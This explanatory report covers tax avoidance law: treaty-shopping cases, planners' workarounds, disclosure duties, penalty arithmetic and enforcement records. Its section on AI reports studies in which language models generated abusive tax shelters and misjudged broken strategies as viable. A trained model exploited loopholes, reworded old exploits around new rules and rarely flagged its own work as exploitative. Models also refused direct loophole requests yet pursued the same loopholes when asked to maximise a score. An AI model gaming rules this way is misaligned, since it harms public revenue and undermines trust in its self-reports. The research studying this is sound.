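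Ropes & Gray's *Court of Appeal delivers clarity* predicts that *Burlington* will be an essential reference for applying the PPT in Britain's treaties and may be influential abroad. The reasoning about object and purpose also applies to the PPT, but Burlington would have had a weaker case under that test. The PPT omits the phrase "take advantage of", so HMRC would need to show only that obtaining the exemption was a principal purpose. Burlington would then have to rely on the exception. Falk expressly left open how the case would have ended without that phrase.

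The OECD's example of the assigned dividends would also have been difficult for Burlington. In the example, as in Burlington's case, an independent institution acquires a right to income that is worth more to it because of a treaty. SAAD had already received its principal, so it too sold only a right to income, although that was all it had left, whereas the company in the example keeps its shares. The court did not discuss the example. Burlington's best answers would have been that it had traded in such claims for years and that SAAD was indifferent to the treaty.

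### The first PPT cases in India

In what Wolters Kluwer's *Lowy* calls the first case on the principal purpose test itself, the Delhi bench of India's Income Tax Appellate Tribunal allowed treaty benefits to SC Lowy, a Luxembourg investment company with income from India. The Indian tax authority had argued that the company was a conduit without a commercial rationale and that its Luxembourg residency certificate proved little. According to Mondaq's *ITAT Delhi examines principal purpose test and allows the benefit*, the authority also said that SC Lowy had incurred no expenditure in Luxembourg.

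The precedent now looks weak. EY's *Delhi ITAT rules on principal purpose test* (2025) reports that the tribunal wanted evidence that the arrangement was "only" for the purpose of obtaining treaty benefits, although under the PPT this need only be one of the principal purposes. The tribunal also relied on the Delhi High Court's ruling for Tiger Global, which the Supreme Court of India has since reversed. No higher court appears to have ruled on SC Lowy's own case.

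In August 2025 the tribunal's Mumbai bench decided seven appeals by Irish companies that leased aircraft to Indian airlines. The lead company, TFDAC Ireland II, leased three aircraft to IndiGo. TFDAC had no staff, an Irish management firm handled its daily business, and its ultimate parent was a Cayman Islands fund. The tax authority regarded it as a shell and taxed it at 10% of its gross rent.

The Income Tax Appellate Tribunal held that the PPT was not yet part of the Indian law that applied to these companies. India had formally notified both its treaty with Ireland and the multilateral convention, but had not issued a separate notice of how the convention changed the treaty. The tribunal thought a 2023 Supreme Court ruling about Nestlé required such a notice. KPMG's *Flash News Kosi Aviation* reports that the Delhi bench took the same view in a batch of 75 appeals.

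In case it was wrong about this, the Mumbai tribunal also considered whether the companies would pass the PPT. It found that they would, because Ireland is a natural place to lease aircraft from, with 19 of the 20 largest lessors and about 60% of the world's leasing. The group also leased aircraft to airlines in China and Korea, and India's treaties with Sweden, the Netherlands and some other countries offered similar relief.

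These facts explain why the group chose Ireland over Sweden. They do less to explain why a Cayman Islands fund needed a company in any treaty country. Some of the tribunal's other reasons are weaker:

- It noted that the group had formed the company in April 2018 and signed the leases in February 2019, before the convention took effect. But India and Ireland had both signed the convention in June 2017, so the group could have seen the change coming.
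- It found at one point that the company had adequate staff, after saying that a company of this kind did not need employees.
- It relied on an OECD example about a regional service company, which keeps its treaty benefits on the assumption that it works through "its own personnel".
- It required the tax authority to prove that the treaty benefit was the "dominant purpose", which is a much higher threshold than the one in the text.

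India's tax authority has appealed to the High Court, according to RegFollower. The Tiger Global ruling may help the authority, because the Mumbai tribunal had treated the lessors' Irish residency certificates as nearly conclusive. The December rules are unlikely to help the lead company. Business Today's *GAAR, PPT and tax residency* (2026) says they protect qualifying investments made before April 2017, and the company did not exist until a year later. But the lessors' argument about the missing notice does not depend on the certificates, so they could still win without any court deciding what their purposes were.

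### Does the exception protect ordinary investors?

The main objection to the PPT is that its purpose threshold catches ordinary investment. Companies compare taxes before they invest, and Falk has suggested that directors might be wrong to ignore a valuable tax relief when deciding how to fund a company. Countries sign treaties partly so that lower taxes will influence such decisions. If any relief large enough to matter counted as a principal purpose, the test would put treaty benefits at risk for the investors the treaty had attracted.

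The OECD's reply includes the example of a manufacturer that wants to build a factory abroad, where costs are lower. Three countries offer similar conditions, and the company picks the only one that has a tax treaty with its home country. According to the commentary, the PPT does not apply because the company's principal purposes are to expand and to lower its costs.

Whether tax was a principal purpose depends on how one defines the arrangement, as in the American cases on economic substance. The manufacturer would build a factory somewhere anyway, but the treaty is the only reason given for building it in that country. An official who asked about the location instead of the factory could reasonably find a principal tax purpose. The commentary's second argument is more convincing. Treaties exist to encourage cross-border investment, and the two countries hoped to attract real factories like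 this one, so the exception would protect the manufacturer even if treaty relief was a principal purpose.

Some scholars would apply the PPT mainly by looking to the treaty's aims. Lang (2020), in *The Signalling Function of Article 29(9) of the OECD Model*, argues that the PPT is not a separate legal basis for denying benefits and merely emphasises that courts should interpret treaties in light of their purpose. *The PPT in Post-BEPS Tax Treaty Law* accepts that the PPT is a general anti-avoidance rule, but argues that nobody may use it to add requirements the treaty's parties never intended. On that view, an official could not deny a company relief just because it had no employees, unless the treaty's aims required it to have some.

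Lang's reading would reassure investors, but it would give the PPT little effect. In *Alta Energy*, Côté also looked to the treaty's purpose, and she found nothing in it against treaty shopping. The countries that adopted the PPT presumably wanted such cases decided differently. In 2017 the OECD changed the model treaty's preamble to state that the parties do not intend to create opportunities for treaty shopping. A court applying the exception to a treaty with this preamble has to weigh that aim alongside the encouragement of investment.

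The exception therefore protects some investors better than others. The company that raises its stake from 24% to 25% can cite the treaty's own threshold, and the manufacturer can show its factory. An investment fund has a harder case to make because its investors may live in many countries. In one OECD example, a fund's withholding tax on foreign dividends falls from 30% to 10%, and the fund keeps the relief even though some of its investors could not have claimed it themselves. But most of the fund's investors live in its own country, and none joined because of a particular investment. The example does not cover a fund whose investors nearly all live elsewhere. Such a fund might struggle to show that the treaty was meant to benefit the people who receive its income, even if it had sound commercial reasons for its location.

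## How planners respond, and what disclosure duties and penalties add

Planners read court decisions and design their next plan around the test they expect to face. They wait between steps, leave later steps unsigned, add a small risk, record a business reason, divide the work among several companies and advisers, or buy a legal opinion. Courts and legislatures have countered most of these moves, but a court can judge only a series of steps that someone has brought before it. Tax authorities therefore also depend on duties to report schemes and on penalties for planners who lose.

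### Designing around the tests

A planner can wait between steps to weaken a challenge under the interdependence and end result tests, because a long gap makes it harder to prove that the steps belonged to one plan. Courts responded by treating the gap only as evidence. Regulators sometimes prefer a fixed period. If a partner puts property into a partnership and takes money out within two years, US Treasury regulations presume that the partner sold the property. After two years, they presume that the partner did not. Either side can rebut the presumption with clear enough facts, but waiting 25 months considerably improves the planner's odds.

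Planners leave later steps unsigned to avoid the binding commitment test. But American courts mostly turned to the other two tests, and British and Canadian courts can join steps without any commitment. The planner still risks the other side backing out of an unsigned step, though that risk hardly exists when one family owns every company.

Planners add a small risk to remove the practical certainty that British courts look for, or to show American courts that the taxpayer's economic position changed. British judges disregarded the risks that Scottish Provident and UBS had added, and in the United States a token profit does not help much under section 7701(o). Larger risks can still work, as Perrigo's did, but the planner then accepts a serious chance of loss in exchange for the tax saving.

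Purpose tests encourage planners to write down a business reason. Courts may look at when the planner wrote it, as with Dr. Patel's late business plan, or infer the purpose from the scheme itself, as in Australia. Canada's 2024 amendments made a business reason less useful. In *Coltec*, the court did not accept a business reason that applied only to the wider project.

Dividing the work does not satisfy any of the tests, but it can keep the authority from ever applying one. Suppose the owner in the 100-unit example asks one law firm to form the new company, another to transfer the asset, and an accountant to wind the company up in the next tax year. Each of them does routine work and can honestly describe it that way. An official who looks only at the liquidation sees that the owner correctly reported a gain of 60 and paid 12 in tax. A court that knew about all the steps could join them as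 readily as the Tenth Circuit joined those of the True family's companies. But the authority would first have to learn that the liquidation was part of a series, and every test in the earlier sections assumes that it already knows this.

### Legal opinions as insurance

A tax lawyer's opinion mostly protects the client from penalties, and does less to protect the tax saving. A client who relied on one in good faith has a defence to many American penalties, and the required level of confidence can be modest. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) explains that a taxpayer who discloses a strategy may avoid penalties if at least one legal authority provides a "reasonable basis" for it. The paper adds that many strategies that meet this standard would fail in court, and that the taxpayers who use them hope not to be audited.

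This created a market for opinions written to accompany a scheme. In 2004 Congress barred taxpayers, for transactions they must report, from defending themselves with an opinion from an adviser who helped to organise or sell the scheme, or whose fee depended on the tax result. No adviser's opinion is a defence against the economic substance penalty, which dates from 2010.

The 2004 rule is easy to defend because an adviser with a stake in the sale is a poor judge of it. The 2010 rule is harder on honest taxpayers. A company can take careful advice on a question that divides appeals judges, as in *Liberty Global*, and still face the penalty.

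### Duties to report schemes

A reporting duty requires someone who already knows the whole plan to disclose it. According to the Tax Justice Network's *Reporting of Tax Avoidance Schemes*, multinationals are more likely to use avoidance schemes without such a duty, and tax authorities find it harder to decide whom to audit.

Michel (2026), in *Indicator deep dive*, traces disclosure duties to the United States, which in 1984 required promoters to report the tax shelters they sold and from 2000 required taxpayers to report too. Britain's regime, DOTAS, dates from 2004. In 2015 the OECD recommended such rules only as "best practices", and very few countries adopted them until the European Union passed a directive, usually called DAC6, in 2018.

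| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Taxpayers, and advisers who earn more than a set fee | Usually the promoter. The client if the promoter is abroad or legal privilege prevents a report | Usually an adviser or other intermediary. The client if no intermediary can report |
| **What** | Schemes the IRS has listed, and others with features such as confidentiality or very large losses | Schemes with set features and a tax advantage as a main benefit | Cross-border arrangements with set features |
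| **When** | Taxpayers with their return. Advisers by the end of the month after the quarter in which they became involved | Promoters within five days of offering the scheme | Within 30 days |
| **Penalty for not reporting** | Taxpayers: 75% of the tax reduction, up to a cap. Advisers: $50,000, and at least $200,000 for listed schemes | Up to £600 a day for promoters. A tribunal can go up to £1 million | Each country sets its own |

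The features that make a scheme reportable are called hallmarks. Some describe how an adviser sells a scheme. If the client has to keep it confidential, or the fee is a share of the tax saved, it is probably a product and not ordinary advice. Other hallmarks describe what a scheme does. One of Michel's examples is turning highly taxed income into lightly taxed capital gains, which fits the owner in the 100-unit example. Hallmarks that describe the mechanism work best on schemes the authority already understands, but those that describe the sale can also catch new ones.

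In Britain, HMRC gives each reported scheme a number, which the promoter passes on to clients and they must put on their tax returns, so HMRC can find every user at once. Since 2014 it has also been able to demand the disputed tax from those users before a court decides the case. This removes much of the benefit of delay, which can be large. A dispute over a 2003–04 gilt scheme, for example, reached a tribunal in 2022.

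The American penalty on taxpayers is weak because it is capped at $200,000 for a company, and at much less for individuals and for schemes that the IRS has not listed. Liberty Global was suing for a refund of about $110 million. For a company with that much at stake, the longer time limit probably matters more than the penalty. The IRS can assess the tax on an unreported listed scheme until a year after somebody reports it.

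Advisers and taxpayers have also challenged the reporting rules in court. In *Mann Construction v. United States* (2022), the Sixth Circuit set aside the notice that made one kind of scheme reportable, because the IRS had issued it without consulting the public. The court in *Liberty Global* invalidated the Treasury's regulation for a similar reason.

#### Europe's directive and its critics

The European rules have the broadest definition of an adviser. The European Commission (2018) lists anyone who designs, markets or organises a reportable arrangement, makes it available or manages its implementation, including accountants, lawyers and banks. *Council Directive (EU) 2018/822* (Council of the European Union, 2018) also covers people who know, or could reasonably be expected to know, that they are helping with one. This partly addresses planners who divide the work. The accountant who winds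 up the new company can escape the duty by showing that they did not know about the rest of the plan, but the duty then falls on someone else, and in the end on the client.

The national authorities share the reports with each other. Simmons & Simmons' *Mandatory disclosure of EU cross-border tax planning arrangements* describes a further update every three months for schemes that an adviser can sell to many clients.

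The results have disappointed many people. According to Loyens & Loeff, the Commission's own evaluation found that countries apply the rules differently and that the data has problems with quality and use. The EU's auditors had raised much the same concerns in 2024. Vague hallmarks also lead to what Arthur Cox (2026) calls "defensive reporting", in which advisers report ordinary transactions to be safe. Many harmless reports can make a scheme nearly as hard to find as if there were no reports at all.

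Revenue figures give only a rough idea of the value of disclosure duties. Bloomberg Law's *EU Tax Data Exchange Regime Nets €6.8 Billion in Revenues* (2025) attributes about €5.6 billion of that annual total to a different rule, which requires multinationals to report their profits country by country. That leaves at most €1.2 billion a year for DAC6 and everything else. But a scheme that a planner drops because of DAC6 brings in no traceable revenue, so the figure is weak evidence of how much the duty deters.

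In June 2026 the European Commission proposed narrowing the reporting rules, starting in 2028. About 3,000 multinational groups that already pay a 15% global minimum tax would mostly stop reporting, which the Commission expects to save them €300 million a year (European Commission, 2026). The proposal would also delete the hallmarks for confidentiality, contingent fees and standardised documents, which accounted for about 35% of all reports, according to DLA Piper (2026).

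Deleting these hallmarks would reduce the noise, but they are also the ones most likely to catch new arrangements. The proposal would also give advisers 90 days to report instead of 30, and the period would begin only with a first step that makes the arrangement irreversible or legally binding, such as signing a contract. This is a bigger concession than it looks, because a plan can be finished long before the report is due. Evelyn Gregory's whole plan took six days and Project Soy took four. A late report is still early enough for an audit, but it gives a legislature less time to close a gap before other planners use it. A planner might also delay the start of the 90 days by leaving contracts unsigned.

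### Rules aimed at promoters

A promoter collects a fee from every client, and under many arrangements keeps it whether or not the scheme works. Penalizing clients therefore affects the promoter only if it deters new clients, so Britain and the United States have separate rules for promoters.

American advisers must keep lists of the clients they advised on reportable schemes. An adviser who does not hand over a list within 20 business days of a written request can owe $10,000 for each further day. In 2014 Britain let its tax authority, HMRC, impose conditions on promoters with a bad record and monitor those who broke them. Since 2017, anyone who enables an abusive scheme that HMRC later defeats can owe a penalty equal to the fee they received.

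Taking back the fee is a weak deterrent by itself. Suppose a promoter charges 200 clients 3 each, and HMRC finds and defeats the scheme for 30% of them. The promoter loses 180 and keeps 420. A client list or scheme number makes far more difference, because HMRC can use it to find the other 199 clients once it has found one.

### The planner's arithmetic

A simple calculation shows how detection and penalties combine. Let S be the tax saving, c the cost of the plan, f the penalty as a fraction of the tax saved, and p the probability that the authority both finds the plan and wins. Ignore interest. The planner pays c in every case. With probability p, he or she also has to give back S and pay a penalty of fS. The average gain is therefore:

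S − c − pS(1 + f)

The plan pays on average if p is below (S − c) / (S(1 + f)). The owner in the 100-unit example saves 28. If the plan costs 3, the results are:

| Penalty rate | The plan pays if p is below | Average gain if p is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 89% | 16.6 |
| **20%** | 74% | 14.9 |
| **40%** | 64% | 13.2 |
| **60%** | 56% | 11.6 |

In the last column the authority wins every case it brings but finds only three plans in ten, and avoidance is still well worth it. The penalty rate would have to be nearly 200% to remove the average gain by itself. Raising p is more effective. If the authority found every plan and won every case, the owner would end up 3 worse off even with no penalty.

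The calculation also shows why planners do not disclose their plans voluntarily. Under the economic substance doctrine, disclosure cuts the penalty from 40% to 20%. But if the authority wins every case it finds, an owner who discloses loses 8.6 on average, while one who hides the plan gains 13.2. Disclosure leaves the owner better off only if the chance of discovery without it is above about 86%. Adding the American penalty for not reporting, at 75% of the tax saved and without its cap, only reduces the gain from hiding to 6.9. This is a good argument for making advisers report as well, since they face penalties of their own and do not receive the 28 in saved tax.

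A reporting duty mainly stops plans that would clearly fail the tests. The authority must still fight plans with a respectable legal argument in court. If it knows about a plan but has only a 60% chance of winning, the owner still gains 4.8 on average at the 20% rate.

The same formula can include the price of a legal opinion. Suppose an opinion costs 2 and removes a 40% penalty. If p is 30%, it saves 3.4 on average, so it is worth buying. If the penalty were 20%, the opinion would save only 1.7, which is less than its price.

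Real planners are less calculating than this. Some dislike risk or publicity, and litigation is expensive for both sides. Planners also don't know p, and an adviser selling a scheme has an incentive to estimate it low.

### AI that designs schemes

AI first changes the formula by lowering c, the cost of the plan. Blair-Stanek and colleagues note that many American tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour. Cutting the cost from 3 to 0.5 makes little difference to the owner with 28 at stake. But someone who could save only 4, facing a 40% penalty and a 30% chance of being caught, would lose 0.7 on average with the expensive plan and gain 1.8 with the cheap one. Cheap advice could make complicated avoidance worthwhile for many people who now find it too expensive, and each new case would be worth less to an auditor.

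The 2025 study by Blair-Stanek and colleagues is the best-known test of whether AI models can do tax planners' work, though the models it tested are now old. The researchers reconstructed 36 known American tax strategies, most of them from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions. The strategies had two to nine steps, with an average of 4.3, and each took an expert at least nine hours to write up and check.

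The models were poor at spotting plans that fail. The researchers changed one step in each strategy so that the strategy could no longer work, then asked whether it was still "viable", meaning legally arguable. An expert would have rejected all 36 altered strategies, but OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Google's Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted 20. All three rejected every altered strategy when asked whether it was correct, but the researchers had revised the altered steps until the models did so.

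Two earlier models also wrote strategies from scratch, given only the relevant law, the client's situation and the goal. An expert judged that 11 of the 36 by o1-preview worked, and 7 of the 36 by Claude 3.5. One of o1-preview's appeared to be new. It uses a pooled investment fund and a straddle, a pair of positions in which one gains what the other loses:

1. The taxpayer starts with the largest share of the fund, say 80%. The fund closes the losing position at a loss of 100, and 80 of that loss goes to the taxpayer.
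2. The other investors put in more money, which reduces the taxpayer's share to, say, 20%.
3. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning position at a gain of 100. Only 20 of the gain goes to the taxpayer.

The fund has broken even, but the taxpayer has a net tax loss of 60. Closing both positions in one year avoids the rules Congress wrote to stop abuse of straddles. The researchers searched for earlier descriptions of the plan and found none. It might not survive the economic substance doctrine, because a pair of positions that cancel out looks a lot like the schemes in *Ramsay* and *Knetsch*, though a court would notice this only if it saw all three steps together.

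An experiment suggests models can find loopholes without being asked to. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built simulations of 32 real sets of rules, on subjects such as drug patents and airline tickets, and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then trained a model by rewarding it for good outcomes under the rules. The trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes. The same model without the training found 43% when the researchers prompted it repeatedly, and 54% when they took many separate answers. These loopholes were public knowledge, so the model may have remembered some of them, but memory doesn't explain as easily why the trained version found more.

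Making the penalties in the simulation up to 20 times larger delayed the model's first discovery of a loophole but barely changed how many it found in the end. This is consistent with the planner's formula, which multiplies the penalty by the chance of incurring it, because a strategy that complies with every written rule may never incur one. In longer runs, the model kept finding new loopholes as old ones were closed one at a time, and some of its later strategies used the old mechanism, reworded to comply with the new rule.

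The model again judged its own work poorly. When Liu and colleagues asked it to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. Models often refused a direct request to find loopholes, but almost never refused to maximise a score under the same rules. *Superintelligence and Law*, a 2026 law paper, quotes a prediction that an AI told to seek "maximum profit legally" would find some hacks too complicated for people ever to notice, so their p in the formula would be zero.

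### AI that looks for them

Tax authorities can use the same search before planners do. In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) wrote part of the tax and company law of several countries as computer code. Their program then tried different ways for a multinational to set up subsidiaries and license a patent among them. It compared only structures that did the same business in the same countries, which should leave about the same profit after tax. Where some kept much more, the program checked which legal provisions they shared. The most profitable group of structures relied on two Dutch provisions central to the "Dutch sandwich", a notorious scheme for moving profits to tax havens.

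The method has a built-in counterfactual because each structure can be compared with others that have the same business. It also examines whole series of steps instead of single steps. One limit is the work needed to translate the law into code. Another is that the program could only add a subsidiary, license the patent or transfer it, while a planner would have many more options. Finding a scheme that was already famous is also an easier test than finding a new one.

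Language models may make the translation easier. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, a 2025 study of the American tax code, GPT-4o found a known inconsistency with only one of three prompting methods, but was useful for turning the statute into formal rules that a logic program could check reliably. Blair-Stanek and colleagues have given all 36 of their strategies to IRS researchers but published only five, to avoid helping planners.

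The uses that tax authorities describe mostly concern evasion. Newpost.gr's *Ο «αλγόριθμος» της εφορίας* (October 2026) describes how the Greek authority analyses business transactions to find companies that fail to pay over VAT or keep changing their tax numbers. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Skatteetaten advarer om ny skattesvindel med kunstig intelligens* reports that Norway's tax authority has found more than 2 billion kroner in false deductions, worth about 440 million in tax, in a crackdown on fraudsters who used AI to produce fake documents. In these cases the authority is looking for something false. To find avoidance, it would have to collect true records from several companies and advisers, work out that they belong together, and then decide what the steps were for.

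## What the record shows about stopping well-advised taxpayers

Britain's tax authority wins most of the avoidance cases it takes to court, and the IRS has recovered billions from one notorious scheme. It is much less clear how far governments have reduced avoidance by people with good advisers. Cases won, schemes abandoned, revenue recovered and revenue still lost are separate measures, and a government can do well on one and badly on another.

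### Cases won

The IRS's annual statistics do not show how often the agency asserts the economic substance penalty or how often it succeeds, according to Proskauer's *Economic substance doctrine penalty lie in wait for taxpayers*.

In *Corporate Shams*, Blank and Staudt (2012) reviewed nearly 1,000 Supreme Court tax cases decided since 1909. For those in which the government alleged corporate tax abuse, they used statistical models to identify which factors were associated with a government win. The government did better when the transaction was highly complex, the company's tax and accounting positions were inconsistent, or the company wanted a large refund. Business purpose mattered less than the attention scholars give it would suggest.

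Liberty Global's refund suit fits this pattern, though Perrigo also sued for a large refund and won at trial. The Supreme Court chooses which cases it hears, so the study is a better guide to what troubles judges than to how often the government wins.

Britain and Canada have simpler counts. Each year HMRC lists the decisions that it thought involved avoidance, and Ross Martin's *HMRC v tax avoidance litigation league table* adds them up. Knowledge Bureau's *CRA Gives Guidance on GAAR Rulings* (2013) reports the Canada Revenue Agency's own figures for the general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR). Osler's *Current assessing trends* compares GAAR rulings before and after *Oxford Properties*, a 2018 appeal that the government won. Canadian Tax Focus' *Is sham a successful argument for the Crown* covers 99 cases about the GAAR or about sham, the government's claim that the documents misrepresent the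 real deal.

| | Cases | Government won | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain, all avoidance litigation, 2022–23 to 2024–25** | 142 | 87% | Ross Martin |
| **Britain, cases decided on avoidance itself, 2024–25** | 37 | 84% | Ross Martin |
| **Canada, GAAR, 1988 to 2013** | 52 | 50% | Knowledge Bureau |
| **Canada, GAAR, after *Canada Trustco*, 2005 to 2013** | 31 | 58% | Knowledge Bureau |
| **Canada, GAAR, after *Oxford Properties*** | Not given | 63% at trial, 86% on appeal | Osler |
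| **Canada, sham arguments** | 27 | 33% | Canadian Tax Focus |

Partial wins count as wins in the British figures, and HMRC decides which disputes to include. Osler's percentages could come from as few as eight trials and seven appeals. The Canadian government does seem to have improved its record, since it won only 8 of the 21 GAAR cases before *Canada Trustco*. Its tax agency attributes this to understanding the rule better.

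### Why a win rate cannot measure deterrence

By 2013 the Canadian agency's committee had recommended using the GAAR in 865 files, but courts had decided only 52. A taxpayer who expects to lose usually pays, and an authority that expects to lose usually drops the case, so the disputes that reach a judge tend to be close. An even split like Canada's, with 26 wins for each side, could therefore occur under either a strict or a lax rule.

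HMRC's much higher win rate needs another explanation. HMRC may drop weak cases because a defeat would help everyone else who used the same scheme. Some users of mass-marketed schemes also had reason to fight hopeless cases while delay let them keep the disputed tax.

The government's success also varied with the arguments it made. In the Canadian study, it won 44% of the time when it argued sham alone but only 18% when it also relied on the GAAR. The study suggests that the government may use both arguments as a last resort in weak cases.

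In Federal Tax Procedure (2025), a former Justice Department lawyer describes how such choices shaped his own results. He won four of the government's appeals from district courts and lost seven. New lawyers got the easier cases. The government's appeals were harder because a judge or jury had already rejected its position. Proskauer reports that government lawyers have recently conceded the economic substance penalty in several cases during litigation. Those concessions would not show up as losses in a count of court decisions.

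The tax authority's win rate in court also leaves out plans that nobody discovers. Suppose planners carry out 1,000 plans and the authority finds 200. The owners of 180 pay the tax without going to court, and the authority wins 17 of the other 20 cases. Its win rate is 85%, but it has stopped only 197 of the 1,000 plans.

Now suppose a stricter law leads 500 planners to give up, mostly those with the weakest plans. The authority finds 100 of the remaining plans, 20 go to court, and the authority wins 11. Its win rate has fallen to 55% even though avoidance has halved.

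### The tax that Britain still loses

HMRC tries to measure the loss directly by estimating the tax gap, the difference between the tax that should in theory be paid and what it collects. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2026) puts the gap for 2024–25 at £59.2 billion, or 6.4% of all tax due. Avoidance made up 1% of the gap, according to BGM's *Latest tax gap sets another record*, which implies roughly £0.6 billion. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025) estimated that avoidance accounted for £0.7 billion in 2023–24, about half of it corporation tax.

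HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025) reports that avoidance through schemes marketed to individuals fell from £1.5 billion in 2005–06 to about £0.5 billion. HMRC then changed its method and, in June 2025, published an estimate of £0.2 billion for marketed schemes. At least part of that last drop may therefore come from the new method rather than from a change in what taxpayers did.

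The total gap is uncertain too. HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026) shows that the estimate for 2022–23 rose from 4.8% to 5.7% and then 6.6% in successive editions. TaxWatch's *The tax gap seems to be getting worse* (2026) criticises HMRC for no longer giving each kind of non-compliance as a percentage of the tax due, which makes trends harder to follow.

For well-advised taxpayers, how HMRC defines avoidance matters more than how it measures it. HMRC counts contrived arrangements as avoidance but puts disagreements about what the law means in a separate category, "legal interpretation". A large company with good lawyers will nearly always say that its disagreement is about the law. Legal interpretation made up 12% of the tax gap in 2023–24, or about £5.6 billion on the figures published then.

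TaxWatch's *What should we learn from multinationals about how to tax billionaires* (2026) reports that HMRC has assessed the commodities group Glencore for £1.15 billion, including interest, for the three tax years from 2019 to 2022. HMRC calls the transactions artificial and contrived. But HMRC's estimate of avoidance by all large businesses over those years was about £0.7 billion.

Glencore denies avoiding tax, and an assessment is not a court ruling. Still, if the estimate for the whole sector covers what HMRC regards as avoidance, one company's disputed bill should not exceed it. The figures are better evidence that mass-marketed schemes have declined than that large companies have stopped avoiding tax.

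### Schemes abandoned and planners who adapt

HMRC says that large businesses and reputable advisers have mostly left the avoidance market. It counts about 20 to 30 active promoters, who rarely belong to professional bodies and mainly sell schemes that pay workers through supposed loans. About 36,000 individuals used an avoidance scheme in 2022–23.

Enforcement counts are harder to interpret. In 2025–26, HMRC issued 8 notices ordering promoters to stop selling a scheme, down from 40 the year before. It attributes the drop largely to using other powers earlier. Reports under Britain's disclosure rules have also declined, which could mean that there are fewer schemes or that more go unreported. HMRC was worried enough about unreported schemes to propose making non-disclosure a crime.

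HMRC (2026) also estimates that its litigation wins protected £8.2 billion in 2025–26, up from £7.1 billion, by preventing losses and discouraging other taxpayers from similar arrangements. That is more than ten times its estimate of the avoidance that remains. The £8.2 billion covers tax disputes of every kind, and it is a rough guess because it depends on what HMRC thinks other taxpayers would have done.

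The record on tax treaties is weaker. By 2025, treaty shopping had not fallen significantly after the multilateral convention that spread the principal purpose test. *The limited impact of the BEPS Multilateral Instrument*, from the tax research centre ICTD, attributes this partly to the requirement that both countries ratify the convention and list the treaty.

Countries that serve as conduits have nevertheless adopted the test readily, perhaps because they can gain from it. A company that wants to keep its treaty benefits may move real staff and activity there. The test then changes what companies do, but not necessarily where they pay tax. A judge would see more substance in the new structure, but the country where the dividends or interest originate may collect no more tax than before.

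### The American shelter wave

The United States is the best test of how well a standard works against taxpayers with determined and expensive advisers. Its courts had been applying *Gregory* for more than 50 years when banks, accountants and lawyers began selling a new generation of tax shelters.

#### ACM and Long-Term Capital

In 1988 Colgate-Palmolive sold a subsidiary at a gain of about $105 million. Merrill Lynch offered Colgate a way to create a loss to offset the gain. The following year, companies belonging to Colgate, Merrill Lynch and a Dutch bank formed ACM Partnership. The bank's company held about 83% of the partnership and owed no U.S. tax.

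ACM bought some notes for about $175 million and sold them 24 days later. It received $140 million in cash, plus a right to future payments that varied with interest rates and were worth about $35 million. It had roughly broken even. But because nobody knew the final price, a regulation made ACM spread its cost evenly over six years:

- In the first year, ACM could subtract only a sixth of its cost, about $29 million, from the $140 million in cash. It reported a gain of $111 million, and most of this went to the bank.
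- That left a cost of $146 million to set against payments worth about $35 million. The difference was a loss of $111 million, and by the time ACM reported most of it, Colgate owned nearly the whole partnership.

The Tax Court disallowed the loss in 1997 because the plan had no realistic prospect of a profit apart from tax. The Third Circuit agreed two to one in 1998, although it allowed about $6 million that ACM had actually lost on the future payments. In dissent, Judge McKee called the majority's approach "something akin to a 'smell test'".

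The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose partners included the Nobel laureate Myron Scholes, bought a tax loss from another party. A British company contributed preferred shares to the fund's partnership and later sold its stake to the fund's managers. Because of earlier leasing deals, the shares supposedly had a cost of about $107 million for tax purposes. The partnership sold them for about $1 million, and Long-Term Capital Holdings claimed the difference as a loss for 1997.

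A federal court in Connecticut rejected the claim in 2004. Blank and Staudt cite the case among the government's challenges to technically legal shelters. The judge found that the deal cost more than the fund could expect to earn from it apart from tax benefits, and she upheld a 40% penalty. The fund had legal opinions, but a key written one arrived after the fund had filed its return and relied on unreasonable assumptions about the fund's motives. The Second Circuit affirmed in 2005.

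The courts were less consistent in between. In 2001 alone, appeals courts ruled for UPS, Compaq and the utility company IES Industries in economic substance cases. An adviser who wanted to tell a client that a shelter might survive could cite these decisions. Blank and Staudt also mention IRS estimates of more than $35 billion in deductions from another type of shelter, in which companies bought or leased assets such as city buses and sewers just to depreciate them.

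#### Son of BOSS

Unlike ACM, which was a plan custom-made for a large company, Son of BOSS was a product. Accounting Today's *IRS Collects $3.2 Billion from Son of Boss* describes it as an offshoot of an earlier shelter, BOSS ("bond and option sales strategy"), and says that promoters sold Son of BOSS aggressively to wealthy individuals in the late 1990s and 2000.

In a common version, the client bought an option for, say, 100 and sold a nearly identical one for 99, so the real outlay was 1. The client then put both options into a partnership and claimed that the purchased option added 100 to the tax cost of the partnership interest. The client also claimed that the obligation under the sold option subtracted nothing, because it might never have to be met. On leaving the partnership, the client had an apparent loss of 99. A tax adviser quoted by Accounting Today says promoters used derivatives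 partly because their tax treatment and value were uncertain.

The IRS announced in August 2000 that it would challenge the scheme, and in 2004 it offered a settlement that required clients to give up all their claimed losses. The IRS's *Strong Response to “Son of Boss” Settlement Initiative* says about 85% of the taxpayers it knew about applied. Those who refused faced penalties of up to 40%.

The IRS later reported collecting $3.2 billion from 1,165 taxpayers, about two thirds of the just over 1,800 people it now believed had taken part. The typical payment was almost $1 million, but 18 people paid more than $20 million each. The IRS's *Robust Response for Executive Stock Option Initiative* later put the total at more than $3.7 billion from more than 1,200 taxpayers, with the agency still processing some cases.

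The participation figure probably fell from 85% to two thirds because the IRS found more of the people who had not taken part, which can make a programme look less successful. The IRS was still getting names from promoters' client lists and found at least 500 undisclosed transactions in the year of the offer.

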